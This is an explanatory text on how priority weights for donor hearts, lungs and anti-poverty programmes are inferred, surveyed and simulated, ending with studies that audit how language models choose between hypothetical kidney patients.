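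Some of the adult statuses also appear to be in the wrong order. Medscape's *Novel Strategy Could Improve Heart Transplant Allocation* describes a 2023 study in which status 5 patients had lower survival than status 4 patients, while survival did not differ significantly between statuses 4 and 6. William Parker, one of the researchers, said that most status 5 patients have kidney failure and are also waiting for a kidney. The leaders of the national heart transplant committee replied that the six tiers work well and identify the most urgent patients better than the previous system.

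### The US Candidate Risk Score

Parker and others have proposed replacing the statuses with a US Candidate Risk Score, or US-CRS, which estimates the danger from blood tests and devices. The latest version appeared in *JAMA* on 12 October 2026. UA.News, in *US develops more accurate index for allocating donor hearts*, lists its inputs:

- five laboratory values: albumin, bilirubin, estimated kidney filtration, sodium, and a hormone that rises in heart failure (BNP or NT-proBNP)
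- four types of device: a balloon pump in the aorta, a long-term left ventricular assist device (LVAD), a microaxial pump, and either ECMO, which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, or a temporary surgical assist device

The researchers used records of 33,097 adults who joined the list between January 2019 and August 2025. They counted a patient as a death if she died within six weeks without a transplant or left the list because her condition had worsened. In pairs of one such patient and one who remained stable, the new score ranked the first higher about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the six statuses.

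They then re-ranked the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts that had already been offered. HealthDay (2026) reports that 67% of the people who received a heart would have moved down the order. The table shows how much danger the first candidate in line was in.

| Ranking method | Six-week mortality of the first-ranked candidate |
|---|---|
| Current six statuses | 11.2% |
| US-CRS within the current allocation structure | 15.7% |
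| US-CRS with national ranking | 23.0% |

A higher figure is better in this test because the aim is to put the patients in most danger first. For every 1,000 hearts, the US-CRS would put about 157 candidates who were going to die or deteriorate at the top of the list, compared with 112 now. The extra 45 can't be counted as lives saved, because the top-ranked patient doesn't always get the heart, and someone who would have received one under the current ranking may move down and die waiting. Parker called the result "strongly suggestive" that the new policy could save more lives, but the study didn't estimate deaths prevented or survival after transplant.

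Past allocation decisions distort even the data on who is in danger. The sickest candidates are more likely to get a heart, and they then leave the waiting-list data before anyone sees how long they would have survived without a transplant. A simple model can therefore underestimate how dangerous their condition was. *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*, by Lyden, White and Parker, presented an earlier version of the new model and corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who are still waiting. If only one in four patients with a given condition is still without a transplant after a month, that patient counts as four. This works if the records include whatever made the other three more likely to get a heart.

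Doctors may still have some reason to overuse devices, because the new score still counts them. But the credit for each device depends on observed deaths, so if many healthier patients receive balloon pumps, a refitted model should give the pump less credit. Under a fixed status, using the pump would still raise a patient's priority. Blood results are also harder to manipulate than a treatment plan, though doctors choose when to take the sample.

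American heart allocation puts urgency ahead of predicted survival after transplant, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation*. The US-CRS measures urgency better but keeps that value judgement. The planned points system, called continuous distribution, will raise the question of whether urgency should come first, because it will combine several factors in one score. The Hospitalist quotes the committee's leaders as saying that no single factor will decide who gets an organ, so somebody will have to decide how many points urgency is worth. The *JAMA* study calls for full modelling before any adoption of the US-CRS, partly to check that patients with blood type O or a long-term LVAD would have fair access.

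### Working backwards from PROGRESA

Spending records and heart refusals contain no measure of what each patient stood to gain. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) could estimate the gains from Mexico's PROGRESA programme because the government had introduced it in randomly chosen villages first. From 1997, PROGRESA paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if they kept up doctor's visits or school attendance. In the evaluation, 320 villages joined in the summer of 1998 and 186 had to wait until 2000.

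Within each village, a poverty score ranked the households. The researchers asked what the government would have had to value for that ranking to be the best one. They describe the social value of enrolling a household as

Δ*S* = *μ* × (Δ*v*₀ + λ₁Δ*v*₁ + λ₂Δ*v*₂ + *C*)

Here Δ*v*₀ is the effect on the household's log consumption, Δ*v*₁ the effect on missed school days and Δ*v*₂ the effect on days when young children are sick. The two λs are how much a school day and a sick day count compared with consumption. *C* is the value of giving a household the money even if none of these outcomes changes. The welfare weight, *μ*, is how much a given gain to this household counts, and it can depend on the household's income and size and on the age, education and indigenous status of its head.

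The estimation first uses a causal forest, a method that predicts each household's gains by comparing similar households in villages with and without the programme. The researchers then assume that the government ranked households by Δ*S*, with some random error, and find the values of *μ*, λ and *C* that make the actual ranking most probable. This second step is a discrete choice model with one respondent, the government, which ranked 6,642 households.

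| Difference between households | Priority in the actual ranking | Implied welfare weight | Weight from a 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head is indigenous | +47% | −11.7% | −5.9% |
| One more person | +14% | +5.7% | +1.6% |
| 10% more income | −2% | −1.4% | −1.9% |
| Head is one year older | −2.3% | −1.0% | +0.4% |

The programme ranked indigenous households higher, but the method gives them a lower welfare weight. Their consumption rose more than other households', so a policy that valued everyone's gains equally would have favoured them even more. By the paper's figures, equal weights would have given indigenous households about 4.2 times the priority of otherwise similar households, compared with the 1.47 times they actually had.

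The weight on indigenous households is moderately precise, with a 95% range from about 4% to 19% lower. Other weights are too uncertain to use. The method gives a household 32.8% less weight if its head finished high school, but only about 30 household heads (0.5%) had. Its best estimate for child health implies that the policy treated a prevented sick day as a loss equal to 8% of a day's consumption. Presumably no official wanted children to be ill, and the range around the estimate includes small positive values.

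The survey in the last column asked 315 Mexican residents to divide money between invented households. Björkegren and colleagues consider the results similar to the programme's implied weights, since only the weights on age differed significantly. The survey is weak evidence of similarity on indigenous status, because its margin of error is wide enough to include equal treatment. The respondents were also computer users answering more than 20 years after the programme began.

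### How a wrong estimate becomes a wrong value

The welfare weights depend directly on the estimated gains. Suppose two households, A and B, are tied in the ranking, and leave out *C*. With gains *b*, a tie means that *μ*ᴬ × *b*ᴬ = *μ*ᴮ × *b*ᴮ, so

*μ*ᴬ / *μ*ᴮ = *b*ᴮ / *b*ᴬ

If B gains 15, the same tie can imply three different attitudes to A:

| Estimated gain for A | Implied weight of A relative to B |
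|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.75 |

If A's true gain is 15 and the analyst estimates 20, a government that treats the two equally will seem to value A 25% less. The ranking is the same in all three rows, so it would not reveal the mistake.

These estimates vary with the method. The causal forest put PROGRESA's average effect on log consumption at 0.135, while a standard linear regression put it at 0.07. The ratios in the table would stay the same if the regression halved everyone's estimated gain, but if it also changed who gains most, some of that change would appear in the weights as a difference in values.

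The unit of measurement also matters. Suppose the programme raises one household's monthly consumption from 500 to 600 pesos a head and another's from 1,000 to 1,100. The gains are equal in pesos, so if the two households are tied for priority, their welfare has equal weight. In logarithms, however, the poorer household gains 0.182 and the richer one 0.095, so the same tie implies that the richer household's welfare counts 1.9 times as much. Björkegren and colleagues use logarithms, a common way to express that an extra peso is worth more to a poor person. That view is plausible, but it is a value judgement made before the method is used to infer any values.

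*C* has a similar effect. If A's measured gain is 0.20 and B's is 0.10, a tie implies that A has half the weight of B when *C* is zero. With the paper's estimate of 0.47 for *C*, the comparison becomes 0.67 against 0.57, and A's weight rises to 0.85 of B's. The standard error of *C* is 3.75, eight times the estimate. The researchers' margins of error account for this kind of uncertainty, but they can't account for an outcome that the government cared about and the surveys didn't measure.

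Even an accurate estimate can misrepresent the values of the people who designed the policy. Officials didn't have the results of the experiment when they wrote the poverty score. They classified households as poor or not by income, approximated that classification with other household characteristics, and let village meetings review the list. If they assumed that all households would gain about the same amount, the extra priority for indigenous households would suggest that they favoured those households, and the negative weight would be a judgement that none of them had made. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken beliefs can make the implied preferences differ from the real ones. They present the method as a way to audit a policy after the fact, so that policymakers can see which values their rule implies and change it.

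### Beliefs, values and constraints

Economists call this an identification problem, meaning the same data fit several explanations equally well. It also arises with data on hospital spending and donor hearts.

| Observed decision | Explained by a belief | Explained by a value | Explained by a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital spends little on a patient | She isn't very ill | Her health counts for less | She can't get to the clinic |
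| A centre refuses a 55-year-old's heart | The heart will probably fail | A death after surgery is worse than a death on the list | No surgeon is free |
| A programme ranks an indigenous household higher | It will gain more | Its gains count for more | The score can use only certain household data |

With a million more records of the same kind, researchers could describe the pattern more precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation is right. Dakin and colleagues faced a version of this problem with NICE's past decisions, as do researchers who infer weights from the ranked lists for donor lungs.

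Additional evidence can rule out some explanations for a past decision. If a centre refuses older hearts just as often when surgeons and beds are free, a shortage of either isn't the reason. If its doctors record, before deciding, how long they expect a heart to last, an analyst can use their estimates instead of her own. She can also check whether two policies from the same government imply similar weights, as they should if its values are stable.

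PROGRESA failed that test, at least on indigenous status. In 2003 the government adopted a new poverty score to give more priority to older and smaller households. The implied weight on indigenous households rose from 11.7% below that of other households to about 1.5% above, which was not significantly different from equal weight. The government may have come to value indigenous families more, or the change may have been a side effect of the new formula.

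For organs, the estimated gains would be less reliable because nobody can allocate hearts or livers at random to measure who benefits. An analyst would have to use survival models such as those in the British liver score, which at first underestimated how much patients with cancer gain from a transplant. If doctors recognised the larger benefit and kept giving these patients livers, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the doctors valued people with cancer more than other patients.

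## Lung transplants in the United States: all three sources compared

When American transplant officials redesigned the rules for donor lungs, they used all three kinds of evidence. They estimated the weights implied by the existing rules, asked 196 people what the weights should be, and simulated how many patients would die under different weights. The sources differed most on distance, which seemed to have 81% of the weight under the existing rules but only 10% in the participants' answers.

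### Distance zones and the lung allocation score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules. From November 2017, its software sorted candidates by how far their transplant hospital was from the donor's hospital. Everyone within 250 nautical miles (about 288 ordinary miles) came before everyone between 250 and 500, and so on through six zones. Age and blood type split the zones further into 36 classes, and a candidate in a lower class could never overtake one in a higher class.

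Medical condition counted only within a class, where the software ranked most candidates by their lung allocation score. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, give the formula:

score = 100 × (*P* − 2*W* + 730) / 1,095

*W* is the number of days the candidate is expected to live in the next year without a transplant, and *P* is the number of days in the first year after one. The constants keep the score between 0 and 100. Someone who would live 100 days without a transplant and 330 with one scores 100 × (330 − 200 + 730) / 1,095, or about 79. Someone who would live 330 days without and 350 with scores about 38. One less expected day of life without a transplant raises the score twice as much as one more day after it, so urgency has 67% of the weight and survival 33%.

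The zones often overrode this score. A candidate with a score of 90, who might soon die, ranked below one with a score of 30 if the first was 251 miles away and the second 249. In December 2018 the OPTN's board decided to replace such boundaries with continuous distribution, which gives every candidate a single composite score and is also planned for hearts. The change began with lungs, partly because lung allocation already used a medical score that the new system could build on.

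### The weights implied by the old rules

*A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) examines what the existing rules implied, using match runs, the ranked lists of candidates that the software produces for each donor. The study used 6,466 match runs for adult donors from 2018, with an average of 402 candidates each. Its model is a rank-ordered logit, a discrete choice model that treats each list as a series of choices, with the first candidate chosen from everyone, the second from everyone left, and so on.

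For adult donors, the fitted score was

*v* = 0.040 × LAS − 0.007 × distance − 1.601 × child + 1.008 × blood

LAS is the lung allocation score. "Child" is 1 for candidates under 12 and 0 for everyone else. "Blood" is 1 if the candidate and donor have the same blood type and −1 if they don't.

Stewart and colleagues give an example with two adults:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lung allocation score | 50 | 90 |
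| Distance in nautical miles | 200 | 251 |
| Blood type | same as donor | same as donor |
| Calculation | 2.000 − 1.400 + 1.008 | 3.600 − 1.757 + 1.008 |
| Fitted score | 1.608 | 2.851 |
| Position under the old rules | first | second |

The old rules always put A first, but the weights estimated from those rules put B first. In the logit formula, a gap of 1.243 gives B about a 78% chance of ranking higher. The results differ because the old rules treated distance as decisive between zones and irrelevant within them, while the model has to give every mile the same weight. Its estimate of −0.007 is therefore too large within zones and too small between them.

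The fitted score still put about 90% of pairs of candidates in their old order (the average rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.80). This is limited reassurance, because the lungs go to the first candidate whose team accepts them, so the order near the top of a list of 400 matters far more than the order near the bottom.

The coefficients also allow the criteria to be compared in miles. A drop of 25 points in the lung allocation score lowers a candidate's priority as much as being 143 miles further away, and having a different blood type from the donor is equivalent to 288 miles. Long journeys cost money and can damage lungs, so the weight on distance reflects a mix of beliefs, values and constraints, as do weights inferred from other past decisions. Stewart and colleagues warn that their estimates don't necessarily reflect the value judgements policymakers intended. The OPTN used the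 estimates mainly as a baseline, and as a possible fallback if the transplant community couldn't agree on new weights.

### How 81% becomes 32%

The 81% for distance comes from multiplying each coefficient by the range of its criterion in the data. The furthest candidate was 4,415 miles from the donor, so distance could change the total score by 0.007 × 4,415 = 30.9. The lung allocation score could change the total score by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. These add up to 38.4, and distance accounts for 81% of that.

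But surgeons hardly ever transplant lungs from more than 3,000 miles away, and the median distance under the old rules was under 200 miles. With the same coefficients and a shorter maximum distance, the percentages change a great deal:

| Maximum distance considered | Distance | Lung allocation score | Blood type | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,415 miles | 81% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 1,000 miles | 48% | 27% | 14% | 11% |
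| 500 miles | 32% | 35% | 18% | 15% |
| 250 miles | 19% | 42% | 22% | 17% |

Every row describes the same policy, but distance counts for more than the lung allocation score only if the maximum distance is above 550 miles. A statement like "distance makes up 81% of the policy" is therefore incomplete without the range, and comparing it with a percentage from another source can mislead even if both calculations are correct. The exchange rates don't depend on the maximum distance, so 25 points are worth 143 miles in every row.

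### Asking the transplant community

For the second source, the OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare goals in pairs and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely important). A program then converts the ratings into weights.

Suppose a participant considers urgency twice as important as survival after transplant and six times as important as efficient transport, and considers survival three times as important as transport. A common method is to multiply each goal's ratings against all three goals, counting 1 for the comparison with itself, and take the cube root:

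- urgency: 1 × 2 × 6 = 12, with a cube root of 2.29
- survival: 1/2 × 1 × 3 = 1.5, with a cube root of 1.14
- transport: 1/6 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/18, with a cube root of 0.38

The weights, scaled to add up to 100%, are 60%, 30% and 10%. The participant's answers are consistent, since 2 × 3 = 6. If the participant had rated urgency nine times as important as transport, the answers would conflict, and the method would give weights of about 64%, 28% and 8%.

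In *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, Alcorn (2020) reports the answers of 196 participants. Of these, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients, a group that included recipients' relatives. Participants compared six goals in 15 pairs and answered one more question about two kinds of efficiency. They took eight minutes on average, or about half a minute per comparison. Alcorn reminds the OPTN lung committee, which was designing the policy, that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

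The main results give six groups equal weight so that hospital professionals don't dominate, but this gives the smaller groups disproportionate influence. The four smaller groups, including the general public, had about 49 members in total, a quarter of the participants, but determine two-thirds of the average.

The committee members also did the exercise themselves. The last column shows their final figures from January 2021, as given by OPTN (2021).

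| Criterion | Existing policy | Community | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, or efficient placement | 81% | 10% | 6% |
| Urgency on the waiting list | 7% | 18% | 29% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 13% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 31% |
| Blood type and other biology | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| Having been a living donor | none | 11% | 4% |

The community's figures add up to 98%, presumably because of rounding.

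Some rows compare different things. For lungs from adult donors, the existing policy's 4% for age counted *against* children under 12, while the community's 22% was for giving priority to everyone under 18. The policy's figure for biology covers only blood type, but participants also considered height and antibodies that rule out many donors.

The gap on distance is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Participants rated general goals, such as transplanting the sickest first, and a rating of 3 or 5 can't be converted into the number of miles a lung should travel to reach a sicker patient. If they had typical journeys in mind, their 10% should be compared with a figure closer to 32% than to 81%. They probably wanted distance to count for less than it did, but the two percentages don't show how much less.

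The balance between urgency and survival is easier to compare because the existing formula has explicit weights. Every group gave survival more weight than the formula's 33%. Hospital professionals stayed closest to the formula, with 56% for urgency and 44% for survival. The general public nearly reversed it, with 36% for urgency and 64% for survival, though this group was small. People also disagreed within groups, with some patients and professionals choosing extreme ratings in favour of each side.

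The groups also disagreed about other goals. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked priority for former living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Hospital professionals were the only group to put urgency first.

One participant objected to the question itself, arguing that the difference between survival with and without a transplant is what matters. The British liver score is based on this principle. A weighted sum can express it by giving the two survival forecasts equal weight, if both count days over the same period. But someone who holds this view has no natural answer when asked which forecast is more important.

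### Working backwards from outcomes

The third source was a forecast of how each set of weights would affect patients. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses American transplant data, has a simulator that applies new rules to past donors and candidates. Committees had usually proposed some weights, looked at the simulated results, and revised the weights.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reversed this procedure. In their tool, committee members choose the outcomes they want, and the software finds weights that should produce them. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe how it works:

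1. The researchers generate many random sets of six weights, *w*₁ to *w*₆, and run each through the simulator.
2. For each outcome, such as deaths or median distance, they fit a linear formula to the results: outcome ≈ β₁*w*₁ + β₂*w*₂ + … + β₆*w*₆ + γ.
3. The user chooses an outcome to minimise and sets limits on the others.
4. The software finds the best weights within those limits. Because the formulas are linear, this takes seconds, while running the simulator for every candidate policy would take far too long.

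In one example, the user asks the tool to minimize deaths while keeping the median distance at or below 200 miles and giving young children at least as many transplants, relative to their time on the waiting list, as under the old rules. The tool's weights reduce simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

The researchers repeated the calculation with different distance limits and drew a curve of the fewest waiting-list deaths possible at each distance. The curve bent where placement efficiency had a weight of about 10%, and the committee chose 10%. A lower weight meant that lungs travelled further but few additional patients survived, while a higher weight raised deaths considerably.

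That choice still contains value judgements. The curve counts deaths, regardless of age or quality of life. The tool also required differences in transplant rates between ages, sexes, heights and blood types to be no larger than under the old rules, which made the existing policy the standard for fairness. And no one can determine from a bend in the curve how many extra miles a life is worth. The community had already proposed 10%, which probably made the bend easier to accept.

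### Choosing between urgency and survival

The simulations were less decisive about the balance between urgency and survival. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the paper prepared for the OPTN's board, report six scenarios from the final round of simulation. These two both give placement efficiency 10%:

| | Old rules | Urgency 25%, survival 25% | Urgency 33%, survival 17% |
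|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 231 |
| Recipients who died within two years | 23.38% | 23.44% | 23.71% |
| Median distance in nautical miles | 195 | 353 | 345 |

Both versions prevent many deaths on the waiting list. The committee chose equal weights, and Miller and Alcorn explain that these gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. That advantage is hard to see in the table, where equal weights lead to 29 more deaths on the list and lower the share of recipients who die by 0.27 percentage points. That reduction would save 29 people only over more than 10,000 transplants, roughly three times the number of lung transplants in the United States in 2024. The committee may have counted deaths differently in its chart of combined survival, but on these figures the case for equal weights depends largely on what the community said it wanted.

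Even that support is weaker than it appears. Miller and Alcorn write that the community thought urgency and survival should each make up about a quarter of the score, but the figures are 18% and 19% when the six groups count equally.

### The composite allocation score

Under the final policy, each criterion has a maximum number of points and a rating scale that determines how many a candidate gets. The composite allocation score is the sum of these points, out of 100.

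| Criterion | Maximum points | How candidates earn them |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 25 | On a curve, with most points for people who have only days to live |
| Survival in the five years after transplant | 25 | On a straight line, with the same number of points for each extra day |
| Blood type | 5 | On a curve, with more points if fewer donors match |
| Antibodies against donor tissue | 5 | On the same curve |
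| Height | 5 | On the same curve |
| Being under 18 when listed | 20 | All or nothing |
| Having been a living donor | 5 | All or nothing |
| Travel efficiency (cost) | 5 | Points fall fastest between 45 and 90 miles, where teams switch from driving to flying |
| Proximity efficiency (time and logistics) | 5 | Full points up to 45 miles, then a steep drop to 90 and a gradual one beyond |

The committee took something from each source. The 20 points for children came from the community's answers, and the MIT simulations suggested that going above 20 would hardly increase children's access. Participants wanted about 12% for former living donors, but the committee gave them 5% because so few need new lungs. It also largely dropped the old weight on distance. Federal regulations already forbade ranking patients by where they are listed, except as far as other goals, such as avoiding wasted organs,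 required it.

The rating scales also contain value judgements. The committee made the urgency scale steep because a patient with four days left loses a quarter of her remaining chances when a day passes, while a patient with 100 days left loses only 1%. It made the survival scale straight because each day of life counts equally towards total benefit.

It also extended the survival forecast from one year to five. About 90% of recipients live at least a year, so a one-year forecast hardly distinguishes between them, and several participants had complained that one year was too short. Longer forecasts are not much less accurate than one-year forecasts, but neither kind is very good. Given two patients, the five-year model identifies the one who will live longer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For this reason, some people who commented on the proposal wanted survival to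 count for less.

In practice, predicted survival after transplant counts for less than its 25% weight suggests. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 99 days in the five-year forecasts for 2,803 adults on the waiting list. On a linear scale worth 25 points over five years, 99 days are worth about 1.4 points. Age at listing matters much more, because a candidate listed even a day before turning 18 gets 20 extra points. As with the 81%, a weight's effect on the ranking depends on how much candidates differ on the factor being weighted.

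### Results since March 2023

The new policy took effect on 9 March 2023. In *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, compared the three months before the change with the three months after.

| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the list because of death or being too sick | 52 | 30 |
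| Median distance in nautical miles | 193 | 344 |
| Candidates with a request for an exception to their score | 38 | 120 |
| Transplants for people with blood type O | 308 | 276 |

Total lung transplants rose by 15.9%. The simulation had predicted the distance well, at 353 miles. Deaths and removals fell by about 42%, close to the 40% fall the simulation had predicted for deaths, but the numbers are so small that the match may be luck. There was also no comparison group, and some of the improvement may come from an increase in donors, since a new ranking doesn't add to the supply of lungs.

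Later reports support the fall in deaths. According to HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, the overall death rate on the waiting list was lower than before the policy, while survival in the first six months after transplant stayed the same. Fewer than ten former living donors had joined the list, and all of them received lungs. Shin and colleagues report that the two-year report showed no clear deterioration in short-term survival after transplant. These results do not test the five-year forecasts, because nobody transplanted under the new rules has yet been followed for five years.

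### Half a point for blood type O

Transplants for people with type O blood fell, although the simulation had predicted a rise. As with kidneys, people with type O need a type O donor, but type O lungs can go to anyone. About half of the adults on the list have type O, so the mistake affected a large group.

In July 2023 officials traced the problem to the simulator, which had let type O candidates receive lungs from donors of every blood type. Simulated type O patients therefore found donors far more easily than real ones could, and seemed to need little help from the score. The real matching software screened blood types correctly, so nobody was offered incompatible lungs.

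Blood type had a weight of 5%, but Lyden and colleagues report that type O candidates received only 0.455 points out of 100, even though no blood type is harder to match. The rating scale was so steep that a candidate who could accept half of all donors earned about a tenth of the 5 points available.

The old rules had protected these patients much better. Within each zone and age group, lungs went first to patients with the donor's blood type, so type O patients came first for type O lungs. By Stewart and colleagues' coefficients, sharing the donor's blood type was worth about 50 points on the old lung allocation score, or half its range. The committee had looked at these estimates. One reason Miller and Alcorn mention for the 5% weight is that the old policy also gave blood type about 5%. But that figure depended on the 4,415-mile range, and with a maximum distance of 500 miles, the same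 policy gives blood type 18%.

Papalexopoulos and colleagues write that the committee also used the MIT analysis to help justify a fairly low weight on biology. The analysis had warned that a large weight could give type O patients an unfair advantage. But the MIT tool learned from the registry's simulator, so it may have inherited the error, because optimizing weights for a simulated population also fits them to any mistakes in the simulation.

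On 27 September 2023 the OPTN changed the scale and left the 5% weight alone:

| Blood type | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

Lyden and colleagues compared the periods of about six and a half months before and after the change, adjusting for urgency, height, transplant centre and other differences between patients. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29%, from 40% to 52% of the pre-change rate for type A patients. Type O patients still waited longest, as expected, because the score was not designed to equalise blood types.

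The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the OPTN had used the corrected scale from the start. Over the first six and a half months, about 58 more people with type O would have received lungs, and about 58 fewer people with types A and B. Total deaths on the list would have stayed at about 105, with roughly five fewer among people with type O and five more among the others. This estimate is exploratory, but it suggests that a committee looking only at total deaths would have had no reason to prefer the corrected scale. The reason to correct it was fairness between blood types, which total deaths don't measure.

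Changing one criterion also affected others. Tall candidates had been getting lungs faster than short ones, and this gap narrowed after September 2023 although the points for height stayed the same. The median distance rose again, from 379 miles to 417, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*.

Shin and colleagues also argue that the score's steep urgency curve may favour people who are already too ill to benefit, and that height is a crude guide to whether a donor's lungs will fit. They criticise the registry's simulator, last updated in 2015, because the public version is a black box that outsiders can't easily modify. They have built a replacement whose parts researchers can change separately, which would make it easier to test a new scale before patients depend on it.

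### Other organs in 2026

The OPTN intended to move every organ to continuous distribution. In 2023 HRSA reported that kidney, pancreas and liver policies were in development and that work on hearts had just begun. Three years later the transition is incomplete. Heart allocation still uses six statuses, and Shin and colleagues describe the national system as gradually moving towards the new framework.

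They also raise a newer concern, that transplant organisations sometimes offer organs outside the order set by the policy. The more often this happens, the less the weights determine who gets a transplant. Future match runs would also be a poorer guide to who received the organs, because they would show the order the policy required rather than the one people followed.

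## Language models choosing between patients

If a doctor describes two patients to a general-purpose language model and asks who should get the kidney, the answer depends on values the model acquired in training. Its developers didn't deliberately take those values from patients' utilities, QALYs or past allocations. Nobody can trace them to their sources, whereas the lung committee could trace most of its weights to a survey, a simulation or the old rules.

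Researchers have begun to audit these values using hypothetical patients. The newest models in these studies date from spring 2026.

### Fourteen pairs of kidney patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, two DeepSeek models (V3 and R1) and three Gemini models (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro). They reused 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' research on indecision. The patients differed in age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependents, and nine pairs differed in only one of these. Each model answered the 14 questions in 60 rounds, with its earlier answers from the same round kept in context.

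When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. The models disagreed about dependents. The table shows how often four of the models chose the first patient in each row.

| First patient / second patient | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dependents / one dependent (both aged 32, non-drinkers) | 100% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
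| Aged 18, no dependents / aged 32, two dependents (both non-drinkers) | 100% | 80% | 3% | 97% |
| Two dependents, two drinks a day / one dependent, one drink a day (both aged 32) | 100% | 2% | 82% | 0% |

In the last row, GPT-4o always chose the heavier drinker with more dependents, and Llama 3.3 never did. If a hospital followed a model's advice, who got that kidney would depend on which supplier the hospital had chosen.

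Each model's answers also varied much less than the public's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went to the less popular patient. The models departed from their own usual choice in 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of answers. This compares many people with one model asked many times, and a single person asked repeatedly would also mostly give the same answer. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using one model would get that model's answers every time, so the spread of its answers should be compared with the public's.

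A model that answers uniformly can still change its choice when the questions are asked separately. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice changed in 36% of the pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's never changed. Haiku's changes came in pairs where the patients differed in dependents.

### Age against drinking

Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models all 28 comparisons from Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, 30 times each. Every model agreed with the public about the top two and bottom two of the eight patients. In ranking the middle four, people gave more weight to age than to drinking, and many models did the reverse. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank in 60% of that patient's comparisons and a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily in 53%. People chose them in 56% and 63%, respectively.

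Some models based their choice on a single attribute, regardless of the others. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the one who rarely drank. People made more trade-offs and sometimes chose an old patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

Even this order depended on whether the questions were asked in one conversation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers, but always chose the younger patient when each question was asked separately. Under the same conditions, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the kidney to whoever was labelled "Patient A" when choosing between a young heavy drinker and an equally healthy old patient who rarely drank.

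The models also chose between pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' study of repeated questions. On the easy pairs, where over 90% of people usually agreed, the models made the same choice as people. On the hard pairs, most models often disagreed with the majority. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours she could work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

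### What an exchange rate would require

A designer might want to know how many years of life for a 70-year-old a language model treats as equal to ten years for a 30-year-old. Asking it about the same pair repeatedly can't show this, just as the kidney survey's scores couldn't show how strongly people felt. Under the logit model, an 83% to 17% split implies a score difference of about 1.6, and a 99.8% to 0.2% split implies a difference of about 6.2. But a language model with the second split may only be answering more consistently.

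To find an exchange rate, a researcher has to vary the size of the benefit until the model's choice switches. If a model chooses a young patient who would gain ten years until the old patient would gain 25, its rate for that pair is 2.5 to 1. If the model never switches in the range tested, the researcher can't calculate a finite rate. DeepSeek's answers on age never switched, but the researchers only tested age against drinking and health and did not vary the years gained. GPT-4o ranked age and drinking differently in different conversations, so a rate measured in one conversation might not hold in the next.

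### Training models on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues also let the models choose to flip a coin, as people did in 30% of answers in McElfresh and colleagues' experiment. The models rarely chose this option. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

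The researchers then tried to teach models the public's preferences through fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples. They used choices from 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs. They trained four smaller open models on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and had them predict the last ten.

The best model, Qwen3 14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct at predicting people's choices when they had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when they could also flip a coin. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers scored 78% and 64%, so the language model's general knowledge added little. Both may be close to the highest accuracy possible, because the prompt described the patients but not the respondent. If people split 80% to 20% on every pair, even a perfect model of the public would be wrong 20% of the time.

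Fine-tuning also brought two of the models' preferences closer to people's. Before fine-tuning, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did and the patient with fewer dependents more often.

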